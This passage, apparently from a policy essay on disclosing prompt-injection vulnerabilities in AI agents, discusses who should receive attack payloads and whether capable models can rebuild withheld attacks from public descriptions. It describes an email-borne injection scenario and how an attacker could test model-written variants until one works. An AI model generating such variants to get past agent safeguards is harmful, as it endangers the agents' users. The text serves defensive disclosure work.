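Existing limits on access give good reason to worry about who gets left out. Microsoft decides who may join MAPP "in its sole discretion", the Frontier Model Forum has six large members, and AI companies choose who may take part in their closed bounties. A start-up that can't see current attacks may sell a less secure agent than a competitor that can. Independent researchers also lose the chance Bugtraq once offered them to learn and build a reputation.

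Part of the remedy is to give access according to need. Any vendor whose product fails the test should receive the attack text, regardless of the company's size or membership in an association. For everyone else, a tester can run the attack on their agent and return the results without revealing the text. A start-up could learn, for example, that its agent failed in 200 of 1,000 trials and at which step, which is usually enough to begin a repair.

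Researchers need a different arrangement. For programmes that test safeguards, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests a hybrid in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, adds that many researchers learn their skills in public programmes. Parsons is an executive at a company that runs such programmes, so he has an interest in their growth, but the history of Bugtraq supports his claim. In the email example, anyone could practise on the mock mailbox from day 135, and good public work could count towards becoming a trusted tester.

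Who controls access also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade their reports, notify all affected companies and relevant governments at once, and publish figures on severity and repair times. Because AI companies would fund its rewards, the clearinghouse would need written admission rules and an appeals process that those companies don't control.

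Even a fair access process has to turn some people away, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The objection to restricting access is therefore a strong argument for publishing procedures and opening up test services, but a weak one for sending the payload to everyone who asks.

### Can a model rebuild the payload?

The other objection is that withholding the payload is pointless if an attacker can ask a capable AI model to write it from the public description. Evidence from ordinary software offers some support for this. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* warns that attackers can now turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours. Attackers were already exploiting only one of the roughly 1,090 vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched in November 2026. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, finds this unsurprising because AI is better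 at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting bugs in closed-source software.

A patch shows an attacker which code changed. A description of a prompt injection usually gives no such exact clue, but the attacker may not need one. Suppose a model writes variants of an email containing the injection, and each has a 3% chance of working reliably. An attacker who can test 100 of them on their own copy of the agent has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). For a simple attack on a product that anyone can buy, the objection that attackers can rebuild a withheld attack from its description is therefore largely right.

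The benefit of withholding a payload depends on how long attackers take to rebuild it from the description, compared with how long vendors take to fix the flaw. If rebuilding takes a month and every vendor needs a week, the description can be published at once with little risk, but withholding the payload protects almost nobody if attackers can rebuild it in an afternoon. In the email example, D's product stays unfixed for about 39 weeks after day 90. If its users would face 5 attacks a week with a public payload and 2 with only a description, withholding the payload prevents 3 × 39 = 117 attacks. If models make rebuilding trivial, users face 5 attacks a week either way, and withholding the payload prevents none.

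A better reply is to withhold more than the payload until the flaw is fixed. The day-90 entry gives the technique and the remedy but leaves out the procedure, including what kind of email works and which tools the agent calls. Users can still protect themselves with this information, and an attacker's model has less to work with, although a determined attacker could find the rest by experiment.

Curators can also measure the risk of each entry. Before publication, a vetted tester could give the draft to several capable models in a closed test environment, with a limit of, say, a day and 1,000 attempts, and see whether any of them rebuilds the attack. The tester would also give the same models only the name of the technique. If they succeed equally often with both, the draft adds little danger and the catalogue can publish it. If they succeed only with the draft, the curator should treat it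 like the payload and cut detail until the draft no longer gives them an advantage, or hold it until the products known to be affected are fixed. If no model rebuilds the attack, the curator should record the date and the models' names with the result, because a newer model might succeed a few months later.
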